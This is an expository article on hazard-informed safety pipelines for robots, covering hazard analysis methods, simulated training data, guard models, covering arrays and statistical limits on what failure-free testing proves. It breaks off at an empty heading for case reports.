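# Hazard-informed safety pipelines for robots: from hazard analysis to scenario lists, training data and safety policies

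## What a hazard-informed safety pipeline is and how its five steps connect

A hazard-informed safety pipeline is a procedure for making robots safer. Engineers list what a robot could damage and whom it could injure, work out how, turn the answers into concrete scenarios, and use the scenarios to train or constrain the robot. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) introduced the five-step form of this procedure. Listing hazards was already ordinary practice in machine safety, and robot developers were already training neural networks on simulated scenes. The pipeline combines these practices by having engineers generate training scenes from a hazard list instead of at random.

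### Basic terms

Harm means injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a state or condition that can lead to harm. For example, a full can at the edge of a table is a hazard even if nobody knocks it off. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Risk assessment means finding the hazards, estimating the risk from each, and deciding which risks are too high to accept.

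Standards bodies define harm differently. *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the second edition of ISO 12100, the general machine-safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), limits harm to physical injury and damage to health. *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), a guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), also counts damage to assets and the environment. A robot that smashes a vase without hurting anyone has therefore caused harm only under the IEC definition.

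Engineers have several established methods for finding hazards, and three of them recur in work on robots.

- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design part by part and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" or "late" to each property of the part, looking for departures from what the designer intended. For every credible departure, the team works out possible causes and consequences.
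- In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts ask how each component or process might fail to do its job. They trace what each failure would do, both locally and to the whole system, and can rank the failures to decide which to treat first.
- In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts look at commands and ask when a command would lead to a hazard because a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it, or stops it too soon or too late. They then work backwards to the reasons, which can include a controller's false picture of the world as well as a broken part.

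IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018) is the standard guide to FMEA, and Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains STPA. The methods differ even on a simple job, such as a robot putting a can on a table. A HAZOP team would consider what happens if the gripper lets go late, and an FMEA analyst would consider what happens if its force sensor fails. An STPA analyst would look for situations where the command "release" is dangerous even though every part works, such as when the can is half over the edge.

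### Machine safety for machines with known functions

Under ISO 12100, the designer first determines the limits of the machine: what it is for, how people might foreseeably misuse it, how far its parts move and how long it will last. Next, the designer identifies hazards for every task that people do on or near the machine, including setting it up, clearing a jam and cleaning it. The designer then estimates the risk from each hazard, based on the severity of the harm and its probability. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how likely a hazardous event is and whether people could avoid the harm.

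The estimate is usually rough. ISO's practical guide to the standard, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), includes an example table in which an injury needing more than first aid counts as "moderate". The table rates the risk of such an injury as medium if it is likely and negligible if its probability is remote. The guide treats identifying hazards as the most important step in the process, because people can't reduce a risk they haven't noticed. It also warns that both usual ways of finding hazards have drawbacks, since teams rely too heavily on checklists, which may be incomplete, and working upwards from everything that could go wrong can take prohibitively long.

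Once the designer knows which risks are too high, ISO requires reducing them in a fixed order. The designer first changes the design, for example by using a weaker motor or making a gap too narrow for a finger, then adds guards and protective devices, and finally provides instructions and warnings. Design changes come first because they are likely to keep working, whereas guards fail, people defeat them, and users ignore manuals.

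All of this depends on the first step. ISO defines a machine as linked parts joined "for a specific application", and a specific application gives the designer a finite set of tasks to examine. In one of the draft's examples, a designer who compares a band saw for meat with a band saw for wood must still assess the risks of the different material separately. By that logic, a robot that handles any object its owner chooses would need a new assessment for almost every instruction.

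The draft already lists domestic use among the things to consider, and children among the people a machine might endanger. A washing machine in a family kitchen fits the scheme well enough because the scheme assumes a fixed function. That assumption fails for a machine whose function depends on what its owner says next. ISO (2021) explicitly limits its guidance on machine learning in machinery to applications that act within specific limits, and excludes those designed to act beyond them with unpredictable effects.

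Companies are nonetheless bringing such machines to market. CBS News reported in August that start-ups were beginning to test humanoid robots for home use, though experts expected wider adoption to take years (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen and take out the trash?*, 2026). In October, Frandino described a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for a home cleaning service (*Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, 2026).

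*Learning of Robot Safety Policies via Adversarial Synthetic Scenarios* (Dorofeev, Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026), a follow-up to the original proposal, describes such a robot on its first day in a new house. The robot has general rules, such as "handle fragile objects carefully", but does not know that a knock the everyday cup would survive would break the antique vase. Even a rule about table edges depends on the table's shape, how slippery its surface is, and whether the household has children or pets. Somebody has to supply this local knowledge in a form the robot can use.

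### The five steps

The pipeline is one proposal for doing so. The table follows a single asset, a robot's battery, through steps that Odinokov and Yavorskiy illustrate with scattered examples.

| Step | Takes in | Hands on | Battery example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare assets | The robot, its site and the people there | A full list of what needs protection | The battery pack |
| 2. List exposure modes | The asset list | Ways each asset can become open to harm, without causes | Overheating |
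| 3. Define hazard scenarios | The exposure modes | Chains of cause and effect, concrete enough to test | The cooling control loop malfunctions and the battery overheats |
| 4. Generate simulated data | The scenarios | Thousands of labelled scenes for each scenario | Scenes with a label for whether the battery has passed a temperature threshold |
| 5. Fine-tune models | The labelled scenes | Models that recognise or avoid unsafe states | A detector that picks up the fault |

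In step 1, the analyst lists people (operators, technicians, bystanders), parts of people (limbs, eyesight, psychological safety), the robot and the goods around it, soil, air, and even brand reputation. To avoid blind spots, the analyst may not filter or rank the entries yet. Some of them go beyond harm as defined above.

Step 2 records what could happen, such as a human arm touching a moving actuator or stored goods being dropped, but not the cause. Leveson and Thomas give a good reason for a similar restriction in STPA. They argue that an analyst who names component failures too early easily overlooks less obvious causes. Step 3 adds the causes, so "stored goods could be dropped" becomes "somebody calibrated the gripper's torque wrongly and the load falls". An engineer can then use the scenario in an FMEA or a simulator.

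In step 4, engineers build a digital twin, a detailed 3D simulation of the particular robot and its workplace, and program the failure into it. Software then varies the lighting, camera position, objects blocking the view, people's posture and sensor noise. Labelling is automatic because the simulator holds the exact position of everything in the scene. In step 5, the engineers fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on new data. The aim is for the model to learn a "safety envelope", a boundary between safe and unsafe states that it can recognise from what the robot senses.

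Dorofeev and colleagues define the connections between the steps mathematically. Let *s* be a complete state of the robot and its surroundings. A scenario is a finite sequence of states, *c* = (*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ), in which the system can pass from each state to the next. A hazard is a function *h* with *h*(*s*) = 1 if the state is hazardous and 0 if not. A safety rule is a function *r* with *r*(*s*) = 1 if the state satisfies the rule and 0 if it breaks it. A scenario is hazardous if *h*(*s*ᵢ) = 1 for at least one of its states, and it violates the rule if *r*(*s*ᵢ) = 0 for at least one. Two mappings connect the early steps. *E* assigns to each asset its set of exposure modes, and *G* assigns to each exposure mode its set of hazardous scenarios. In step 4, *h* and *r* provide the labels.

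The definitions do not require *h* and *r* to agree. A perfect rule would be broken in every hazardous state and satisfied in every other, but the definitions also allow a rule that misses half the hazards or forbids harmless acts. Whether a given rule is good depends on facts about homes, tables and children that are not part of the formalism.

The pipeline also lacks two elements of ISO 12100. The first is risk estimation. No step estimates how likely or severe a harm is, so a scratched floor and a scalded child receive the same treatment, and the engineers generate data for every scenario on the list. This becomes a serious problem as the list grows, which happens very quickly when objects, actions and people combine. The second is the preference for safer design. A table with a raised rim, or a soft container in place of a can, would remove much of the danger before anyone trained a model.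 A trained detector is closer to a guard, which ISO ranks second to safer design. A manufacturer can use both, but the pipeline does not prompt engineers to consider design changes.

Odinokov and Yavorskiy present a method and an illustration but no experiment, so their claims that the method is scalable and reproducible are only expectations in that paper. The follow-up adds one small test with a simulated can on a table. Other groups have built comparable systems for the later steps. *WAtcher* (2026), a project on anticipating danger while a robot arm works, starts from a set of constructed hazards and produces 25,434 labelled windows of robot activity, of which 258 (about one per cent) came from a physical arm. Adding a new task takes about an hour, and eight graphics processors produce roughly 1,000 windows every two and a half hours. Steps 3 to 5 are therefore feasible with moderate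 time and computing power, at least for table-top tasks in simulation.

### The kindergarten example

Odinokov and Yavorskiy illustrate the five steps with a humanoid robot in a kindergarten. The robot carries objects, puts things on tables and interacts with the children, who run, change direction without warning and grab things. Under a local safety rule, any object on a table must therefore be at least 10 cm from the edge. The robot's task is to put a can on a table.

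The analyst first lists the assets, which include the children, the teachers and other staff, the robot, the tables and floors, and the kindergarten's reputation. This task has three exposure modes: a child could be exposed to a falling object, a spill, or a collision if the child reaches out suddenly. The analyst then builds a scenario for the falling object, in which the robot puts the can 2 cm from the edge, a child runs past and bumps the table, and the can falls. The 10 cm margin is meant to keep the can from falling after such a bump.

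Engineers then build a digital twin of the classroom and generate scenes with different table sizes, can weights and lighting. They label each scene "safe placement" if the can is more than 10 cm from the edge and "edge violation" if it is closer. Finally, they train a model to find table edges reliably and let it override the task planner, the software that decides what the robot does next, whenever a placement would break the rule. The example does not specify what the robot should do with the can after an override.

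The example shows how a sentence in a safety manual can become something a computer can check, but it also shows weaknesses in the chain. The 10 cm rule exists before step 1, so it does not come from the analysis, and no later step tests whether 10 cm is enough for a light table and a fast child. Two of the three exposure modes drop out after step 2. The child, who is the reason for the scenario, also drops out, because the listed variations concern tables, cans and lighting, and the labels depend only on distance. A model trained on these labels learns to measure that distance. If a can at 11 cm regularly falls when a child hits the table, every such scene is still labelled "safe placement".

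Labelling actions by their outcomes would help. In *WAtcher*, the labels come from events that the system records when it carries out a candidate action, so an outcome can count against an action that looked acceptable. For the kindergarten, the engineers would simulate the bump and record whether the can falls. This would take more resources, and the labels would depend on how realistically the simulated child moves, but the engineers could also work out the margin instead of assuming it.

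### Three forms of output

The results of a hazard analysis can be given to the robot as written rules, a guard model, or a change to the control policy, which is the learned function that turns sensor readings into actions.

Written rules are the most direct product. In STPA, an analyst writes one by restating a hazard as a requirement, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". *ARGOS* (2026) automates a similar step for robots, using a language model to expand short descriptions of situations into hazard scenarios and derive safety requirements from them. People can read, dispute and add to such rules, and software can enforce them. Dorofeev and colleagues envisage a safety policy that gains entries after simulated accidents, such as a ban on approaching the blue vase from above. The same paper describes a "safety chip" that translates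 a user's instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or never happen, and removes any planned action that would break them. Its developers reported a safety rate of 100 per cent in their experiments, but that figure covers only the constraints that users stated, not hazards that nobody thought to mention. A distance rule also doesn't help if the robot misjudges where the table ends.

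A guard model is a separate model that checks a proposed action before the robot carries it out. The kindergarten override is an example, since it leaves the task planner unchanged and lets a second component veto the plan. Odinokov and Yavorskiy also describe SAFER, in which one language model plans the task and another reviews the plan for safety, because a single planner tends to favour finishing the task. Developers can add a guard without retraining the robot, and can test the guard on its own. But a guard adds a second source of error. If it misses a hazard, the action goes ahead. If it raises too many false alarms, the robot stands idle and the owner has a reason to switch the guard off.

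The third option is to retrain the control policy so that the robot puts the can in the middle of the table to begin with. In many new robots this policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Odinokov and Yavorskiy include control models in step 5, but their example stops at the override. The nearest evidence they cite comes from Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, where further training on written reasoning about safety constraints made models much better at respecting them. This evidence is indirect, because those models were answering questions about physical danger rather than moving an arm. A retrained control policy needs no veto when it works, but engineers can't read the rule it has learned and have to infer its limits from tests.

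The forms are easy to combine, and a cautious manufacturer would probably want all of them, but they differ in what an inspector could check. Odinokov and Yavorskiy suggest that regulators could audit the hazard list and the simulated scenes, and that the training datasets could also be used to test the robot. The audit is an attractive idea, but testing on the same scenes used for training would be a mistake, because a model can do well on scenes it has already seen and fail on new ones. *WAtcher*, by contrast, takes its training and validation windows from separate scenes.

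### Deterministic and emergent harm

Odinokov and Yavorskiy want the pipeline to cover two kinds of harm. Deterministic harm has a clear chain of cause and effect that engineers can usually reproduce. For example, an arm exceeds its joint limits and crushes something, or a brake overheats and the robot stops too late. Testing before use, spare components and formal checks of the software help against it. Emergent harm arises from interactions in a large or uncontrolled system, even though each robot works as designed. Their examples are warehouse robots that block one another, delivery robots that change how pedestrians move through a city, and farm robots that raise yields while the soil loses biodiversity.

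Safety engineers know this second pattern well, even from systems without machine learning. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which had leg sensors to detect touchdown. The sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded, as could be expected, and the software responded by shutting down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A missing requirement, rather than a component failure, caused the loss.

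The can in the kindergarten example fits neither category neatly. The harm is deterministic because its chain of events is short and traceable, but no part fails. The robot puts the can down where it planned to, and a child behaves as children normally do. Whether a part has failed is a separate question from whether anyone can trace the cause, and much of what could go wrong in a home is probably mixed in this way.

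Steps 3 and 4 are harder to apply to emergent harm. Most of the sample scenarios for step 3 are malfunctions, and in step 4 engineers inject a failure into the simulation, but emergent harm involves no failure to inject. Odinokov and Yavorskiy propose simulating many robots and people together instead, for example by generating thousands of warehouse layouts and training a model to spot the early signs of a deadlock. That seems reasonable for a warehouse, where the simulated robots can run the same software as the real ones. Pavements are harder to simulate, because the simulation will show how delivery robots change conditions on a pavement only if the simulated pedestrians respond to robots as real ones do. Neither of the two papers tests a harm of that kind.

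## Theory: how many scenarios there are and what a finite list can prove

The first three steps of the pipeline produce a list of hazard scenarios, and the robot's training and safety policies depend on that list. How far engineers can trust it depends partly on three mathematical questions: what the list can express, how long it would have to be, and what engineers can conclude if a robot gets through it without an accident.

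### What the formal model can express

In the formal model of Dorofeev and colleagues, the mappings *E* (from assets to exposure modes) and *G* (from exposure modes to hazardous scenarios) together give the whole list:

*L* = all scenarios in *G*(*e*), for every exposure mode *e* in *E*(*a*), for every asset *a*.

Every scenario in *L* is hazardous by definition, but the definitions do not guarantee that *L* contains every hazardous scenario. A scenario can be missing because the analyst forgot an asset, an exposure mode or a chain of events, and the model has no test for any of these omissions.

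Like the pipeline, the model doesn't estimate risk. Suppose a robot causes a spill once in 100 placements and a scald once in 10,000, and an analyst rates the severity of the spill as 1 and the scald as 1,000. Multiplying probability by severity gives 0.01 for the spill and 0.1 for the scald, so the rarer event deserves attention first. The model can't produce this ranking because the hazard function *h* equals 1 for both. An analyst could fix this by attaching a probability and a severity to each scenario, but the probabilities are hard to find for a home that nobody has observed.

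Because *h* evaluates one state at a time, it can miss a danger that depends on movement. A snapshot of a gripper 5 cm from a child's face does not show whether the gripper is approaching or withdrawing. Adding speed and direction to the state solves that problem, but dangers that depend on earlier events are harder to capture. A gripper that touched raw chicken two minutes ago may look exactly like a clean one, and only the clean one should pick up the salad bowl.

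*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases with temporal logic, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Its rule for gripping is that whenever the robot holds an object, the grip must stay stable until release. Software translates each rule into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states as the robot acts. The automaton's current state summarises everything in the past that matters to the rule, so if engineers add it to *s*, a yes-or-no function of a single state can express the rule. The formal model therefore still works, but it needs a larger state and covers only the rules about history that somebody has thought to write.

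Checking the whole course of a task can reveal safety violations that checking only for completion would miss. Huang and colleagues monitored seven robot control models on 90 simulated kitchen and table-top tasks and found that runs which completed the task still broke temporal rules. In plating and serving tasks, successful runs had about 0.10 violations per safety-relevant event, compared with about 0.06 for all runs. The monitors read exact positions and contacts from the simulator, whereas a robot in a real kitchen has to estimate them.

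### When the rule and the hazard come apart

Under the 10 cm rule in the kindergarten example from Odinokov and Yavorskiy, only the distance to the table edge counts, but whether the can falls depends on other things as well. If a bump sets the can sliding at speed *v*, friction stops it after a distance

*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*),

where *μ* is the coefficient of friction between can and table and *g* is 9.81 m/s². Take a bump that sends the can off at 0.9 metres per second. The can slides 10.3 cm on a table with *μ* = 0.4 and 13.8 cm on a more slippery one with *μ* = 0.3. A can placed 12 cm from the edge satisfies the rule on both tables, and falls off the second. (The figures are illustrative, and a real can might tip over instead.)

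A can may also break the rule without endangering anyone, for example if it stands 8 cm from the edge of a heavy table in an empty, locked room. If engineers treat every violation as an alarm, the fallen can at 12 cm lowers recall (the share of real hazards that raise an alarm), and the harmless can at 8 cm lowers precision (the share of alarms that are correct). Widening the margin to 14 cm would be enough for this particular bump on both tables, but it would also produce more harmless violations and leave no permitted spot on a side table 25 cm wide.

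A useful rule must be violated while the robot can still do something about it, but the formal definitions don't include that condition. They count a scenario as violating a rule if any of its states does, and a can that slides off the table has to cross the last 10 cm on its way. The model would therefore record a violation in the scenario with the can at 12 cm, and the rule would match the hazard, even though the robot has already let go of the can when the violation occurs.

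### Counting the scenes

Dorofeev and colleagues describe a scenario as a combination of objects, robot actions, environmental conditions and human behaviour, and call the number of combinations "astronomically large" without working it out. A modest household gives some idea. With 30 objects, 8 actions, 6 room conditions and 20 human behaviours, there are

30 × 8 × 6 × 20 = 28,800 scenes.

Hazards often depend on two objects together, as when a robot lifts a pan next to a glass. Thirty objects form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, so the number of scenarios becomes 435 × 8 × 6 × 20 = 417,600.

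Both counts are small enough for a computer to simulate every scene. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a preprint from a company in Seoul, reports 30,000 simulated pick-and-place runs in under 14 hours on a single workstation. At that rate, running every scene once would take about 13 hours for the first count and about eight days for the second.

The count grows much larger when scenes are combined into scenarios, which are sequences. If the object and the room stay the same for three steps, but the action and the human behaviour can change at each step, there are 30 × 6 × (8 × 20)³ = 737,280,000 scenarios, which would take about 39 years to simulate at Kim's rate. Even a simple scenario in which a child leaves the room, comes back and leans on the table needs three steps.

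Each category also covers a range of cases, since "puts a cup on the table" includes any distance from the edge and any degree of slipperiness. Kim's simulation varies eight properties of a single task. Dividing the five continuous ones (friction, mass, off-centre weight, size and joint error) into ten bins each, and combining them with the six possible numbers of obstacles and four shapes, would give 2.4 million cells, without counting where the object lies. Kim's 10,000 evenly spread runs with one of the arms could fall in at most 0.4 per cent of them.

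### Covering arrays

Software testers have long had the same problem of too many full combinations to run, and one of their solutions is combinatorial test design. They choose a strength *t* and make sure that every combination of values for any *t* factors appears in at least one test. They call the resulting table of tests a covering array.

Fewer tests are enough because each one covers several pairs at once. A scene with a cup, a placing action, dim light and a running child covers six pairs. The household still needs at least 600 tests to cover every pair, about 2 per cent of the 28,800 combinations, because 30 objects and 20 behaviours form 600 pairs and each test contains only one of these.

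*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the empirical case for the method. One or two factors trigger most software failures, and progressively fewer failures require three or more. In a web server, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value caused roughly 40 per cent of failures, a pair caused another 30 per cent, and three or fewer factors accounted for almost 90 per cent. NIST has not seen a failure that involved more than six factors. In automated driving, the scenario generator ComOpT used combinatorial testing to find many failures in the driving system Apollo, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022).

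Testing every pair of values can miss a hazard that requires three conditions at once. Dorofeev and colleagues illustrate how rare hazards arise with a cup that falls only when the robot has slightly misjudged the edge, the surface is slippery and somebody bumps the table. The sliding formula can reproduce this. Suppose the robot aims to leave the cup 14 cm from the edge, a misjudgement reduces that distance by 3 cm, and a bump again produces a speed of 0.9 metres per second. The first four rows below contain every pair of values for the three factors.

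| Edge misjudged? | Slippery surface? | Bump? | Distance to edge | Slide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 14 cm | None | Stays |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 cm | 13.8 cm | Stays |
| Yes | No | Yes | 11 cm | 10.3 cm | Stays |
| Yes | Yes | No | 11 cm | None | Stays |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 11 cm | 13.8 cm | Falls |

An engineer who ran only the first four tests would achieve complete pairwise coverage and see no failures, but the cup would still fall in the fifth case. In that case, the cup starts more than 10 cm from the edge, so its placement satisfies the kindergarten rule.

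The obvious remedy is a higher strength. Covering all triples in the household takes at least 30 × 20 × 8 = 4,800 tests, which is still manageable. However, the four factors in that count left out two of the three in the cup example, the misjudged edge and the slippery surface. Adding them as yes-or-no factors raises the number of scenes to 115,200, though the minimum for pairs stays at 600. The accident involves five factors in total, because it also requires an action that puts something down and an object that breaks. Covering every combination of five factors takes at least 57,600 tests, half of all the scenes.

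According to NIST, the size of a covering array grows in proportion to *v*ᵗ log *n*, for *n* factors with *v* values each. The array therefore grows much faster with extra values than with extra factors, and NIST recommends keeping the number of values per factor below about ten. A home with 30 kinds of object exceeds that. Engineers can merge objects into broader categories, but they must then assume that the members of each category are equivalent for the purposes of the test, an assumption called "believed equivalence" in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (2021). A "cup" category containing both a supermarket mug and an heirloom would violate this assumption.

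It is also unclear whether the interaction rule carries over to homes. The failure counts come from software, where a fault often appears only when a condition in the code is met. Whether a cup falls depends on continuous quantities that add up, so several small deviations can together cross a threshold that none would cross alone. NIST does not guarantee that every defect will be found. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) notes that a fault may require a combination of more factors than the array covers, so testers usually combine covering arrays with methods such as random testing.

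### What a clean record proves

Engineers can use a covering array to see which combinations they have tested, but not to estimate a failure rate, because its tests don't reflect how often each situation occurs. Estimating that rate requires trials drawn at random from the robot's actual work.

Suppose the robot fails with the same probability *p* on every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, set this probability to 5 per cent:

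(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5 per cent after 600 trials without a failure. At that rate, a robot that puts down 50 objects a day would fail once every four days on average. To show that failures occur less than once in a million placements, a manufacturer would need about three million placements without one.

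A Bayesian estimate used in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a less pessimistic summary of the same record. It starts by treating all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* trials with *f* failures, the estimate is (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or about 0.17 per cent for 600 trials without a failure. This is an average over the rates that remain plausible, whereas 3/*n* is an upper limit, which is usually more relevant to a safety claim.

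An engineer may also want to bound the probabilities of many kinds of accident at once. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) gives the standard correction for *k* possible outcomes, which replaces 3/*n* with ln(*k*/0.05)/*n*. For 100 outcomes the bound is about 7.6/*n*, roughly 2.5 times as large. But the correction requires a known *k*, and in an open-ended home *k* is unknown. The paper also derives an alternative that does not depend on *k*, although it still needs independent trials.

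What a count of zero failures proves depends on what counts as a trial without failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before treating a count of zero as reassuring. With robots, there is the further problem that a machine can avoid accidents by doing nothing. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots that handle objects, no control policy broke the safety requirement on one family of tasks, called Clutter, but the share of runs that were both safe and successful ranged from 0 to 81.2 per cent. The policies at the bottom of that range never completed a task.

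A related problem is that most trials contain no opportunity for the accident. If somebody bumps the table in one trial out of 20, then 600 trials without a fall contain only 30 bumps, and the bound on the chance of a fall, given a bump, is 3/30, or 10 per cent. Huang and colleagues address this by dividing violations by the number of events that could have led to one, such as grasps or releases, instead of by the number of trials.

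The two assumptions behind the formula are harder to fix. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons why failures cluster. Inputs tend to change gradually, so a system that enters a region where it fails may stay there for a while. One error can corrupt the software's internal state and make the next error more likely. Conditions can also get steadily worse, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather. The paper shows that assuming independence can make safety claims too optimistic, though not always. In some cases, a run with no failures should even leave an assessor less confident than a run with a few. A possible reason is that an assessor would also expect an unbroken run of successes if successes came in long clumps.

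Trials in homes clump in this way. Suppose a manufacturer runs 50 trials in each of 12 homes, 600 in total, without a failure. If failures depend mainly on the home, for instance on whether it has a glass table or a toddler, the 50 trials in one home are close to one trial repeated, and the effective sample is 12. Solving (1 − *p*)¹² = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.22, so the robot could fail in up to 22 per cent of homes. Treating all 600 trials as independent would give an upper limit of only 0.5 per cent.

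The failure probability is also unlikely to stay constant across homes. *MANIGUARD* tests this by changing one aspect of a task at a time and checking whether the robot can still complete it safely. Safe success did not persist when the robot's observations changed, and different control policies failed under different changes. Having no failures in one set of kitchens is therefore weak evidence that a robot will be safe in a kitchen that looks different, even if the task is identical.

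### How much has nobody seen yet?

The rule of three bounds the rate of failures. A separate question is how often the robot will meet a situation unlike anything in its records. The standard answer is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking the Enigma cipher. Sort *n* observed situations into kinds, and let *f*₁ be the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. The estimated probability that the next situation is of a kind not yet seen is

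*f*₁/*n*.

Kinds seen exactly once carry information about kinds never seen. If an analyst removes one observation at random from a record of *n*, its kind is missing from the rest exactly when that kind occurred once, which has probability *f*₁/*n*. The next real observation is compared with *n* earlier ones instead of *n* − 1, so its chance of being new is nearly the same. If kind *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the expected value of *f*₁/*n* is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, while the expected unseen probability is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. For large *n* the two are almost equal.

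Suppose a robot's log holds 600 scenes and 90 kinds of scene occur only once. The estimated share of future scenes that will be of a new kind is then 90/600, or 15 per cent. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at no more than 0.617/*n*, which corresponds to a typical error of about three percentage points here. That is accurate enough to tell 15 per cent from 1 per cent, but not to confirm that the unseen share is below one in a thousand. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) adds that, for some distributions, the error can be large relative to the true share, and that relative accuracy is harder to establish for rare events.

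An unseen kind need not be dangerous, so *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software testing, uses the chance of meeting a new kind as an upper bound on the chance of meeting an error. The bound holds when testing has exposed no error, because any remaining error must then belong to a kind that testing has not reached. This requires categories fine enough that no dangerous case shares a kind with a safe one that has already occurred. The bound also applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) defines this bound as the probability that the next *generated* input is of a new kind, and generated inputs may bear little resemblance to what a robot meets in an ordinary kitchen.

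The estimate depends heavily on how the analyst divides scenes into categories. It is 100 per cent if every scene is treated as unique, because *f*₁ then equals *n*, and zero if all scenes go into one category. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. In one public dataset, classifying by activity alone gave 14 categories, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of probability in poorly covered categories rose with each refinement. Under a still finer division of another dataset, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in categories with fewer than five examples, and a set of 275 hospital admissions gave the same figure.

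The agreement between two such different fields depends on how finely the analysts divided each dataset, so it is less impressive than it looks. Pal and colleagues also calculated these results from observed frequencies instead of from *f*₁/*n*, which gives any kind that never occurred a probability of zero. Their 95 per cent therefore measures how thinly the data cover the kinds that did occur. That is still useful, since a robot that has seen a situation once or twice may handle it little better than a new one.

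Good-Turing also assumes independent draws from an unchanging source. Records from one home fit this assumption poorly and can make the estimate too low for other homes. A household has routines, so a robot that spends a month there sees the same scenes repeatedly. Few kinds of scene occur only once, and the estimated chance that the next scene is of a new kind falls, perhaps to 2 per cent. That estimate applies to the same home. In another home, with different furniture and habits, most scenes may be new. An analyst could count kinds of home instead of kinds of scene, but would then need records from many households.

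### Exhaustive lists or the boundary

Odinokov and Yavorskiy rely on an unfiltered list of assets. In the follow-up, Dorofeev and colleagues argue against covering scenarios uniformly, because the informative cases lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, and an adversarial search can find them. The two approaches don't strictly contradict each other, since one applies to assets and the other to scenarios, but they reflect different ideas of where safety comes from.

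Work on automated driving suggests that no finite list of scenarios can be strictly complete. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that the number of possible traffic scenarios is theoretically infinite, and groups them into a finite set of categories. It then adds an imaginary category with a chosen frequency and calculates how much data engineers would need to be confident of having seen every category at least once. For a single category, the calculation is the rule of three in reverse. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 scenes takes about 30,000 independent scenes to observe at least once with 95 per cent confidence. A set of categories can therefore be shown to be complete only down to a chosen frequency, and a severe accident can be rarer than that.

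The relevant standard for driving, ISO 21448, accepts this. As *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains, the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to make the unknown hazardous group as small as possible. It does not define how small is small enough. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if dangerous situations are spread over a long tail of rare events, discovering enough of them may cost more than any developer can afford. Homes probably have a longer tail than motorways, where lanes, signs and vehicles follow common standards.

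Searching for the boundary between safe and unsafe scenarios can take far fewer tests than trying every scenario, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose a can falls when it is closer to the edge than some critical distance and stays put when it is further away. Testing every millimetre from 0 to 50 cm takes 500 placements. An engineer who starts in the middle and halves the remaining interval each time can locate the critical distance to the nearest millimetre in nine placements.

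The shortcut works only if safety changes once along the line. If there is a hot plate in the middle of the table, safe positions surround the dangerous region, and the search can converge on the table edge without testing a point inside it. Someone has to know that hot plates exist and matter, and the asset list and exposure modes provide that information. Someone also has to choose which quantities the search varies, because varying distance alone would never reveal that friction mattered.

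Kim first ran 20,000 simulated trials, spread evenly over the range of conditions, to find where the success rate lay between 30 and 70 per cent, and then ran 10,000 more inside that zone. A risk model trained on the first set had an AUC of 0.754, so it rated a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one about 75 per cent of the time. Adding the focused runs raised the AUC to 0.780. The improvement is small, and part of it may come from having more data, because Kim does not compare it with the effect of 10,000 additional evenly spread runs. The focused runs also target the boundary between success and failure at the task, and failure here includes timeouts, which harm nobody. Timeouts were the most common kind of failure in the first stage for the arm used in the focused runs.

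The share of boundary cases that fail does not measure the failure rate in ordinary use, however long the search runs, because the search picks cases that are difficult. If half of them end in a fall, the owner might see a fall every week or once in a lifetime. Likewise, if a search stops because it has found nothing new, neither 3/*n* nor *f*₁/*n* applies unless the search draws cases with the same frequencies as in household use. A manufacturer that wants to state a failure rate has to sample ordinary use separately, across many homes.

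## Case reports: hazard analyses carried out on real robot designs

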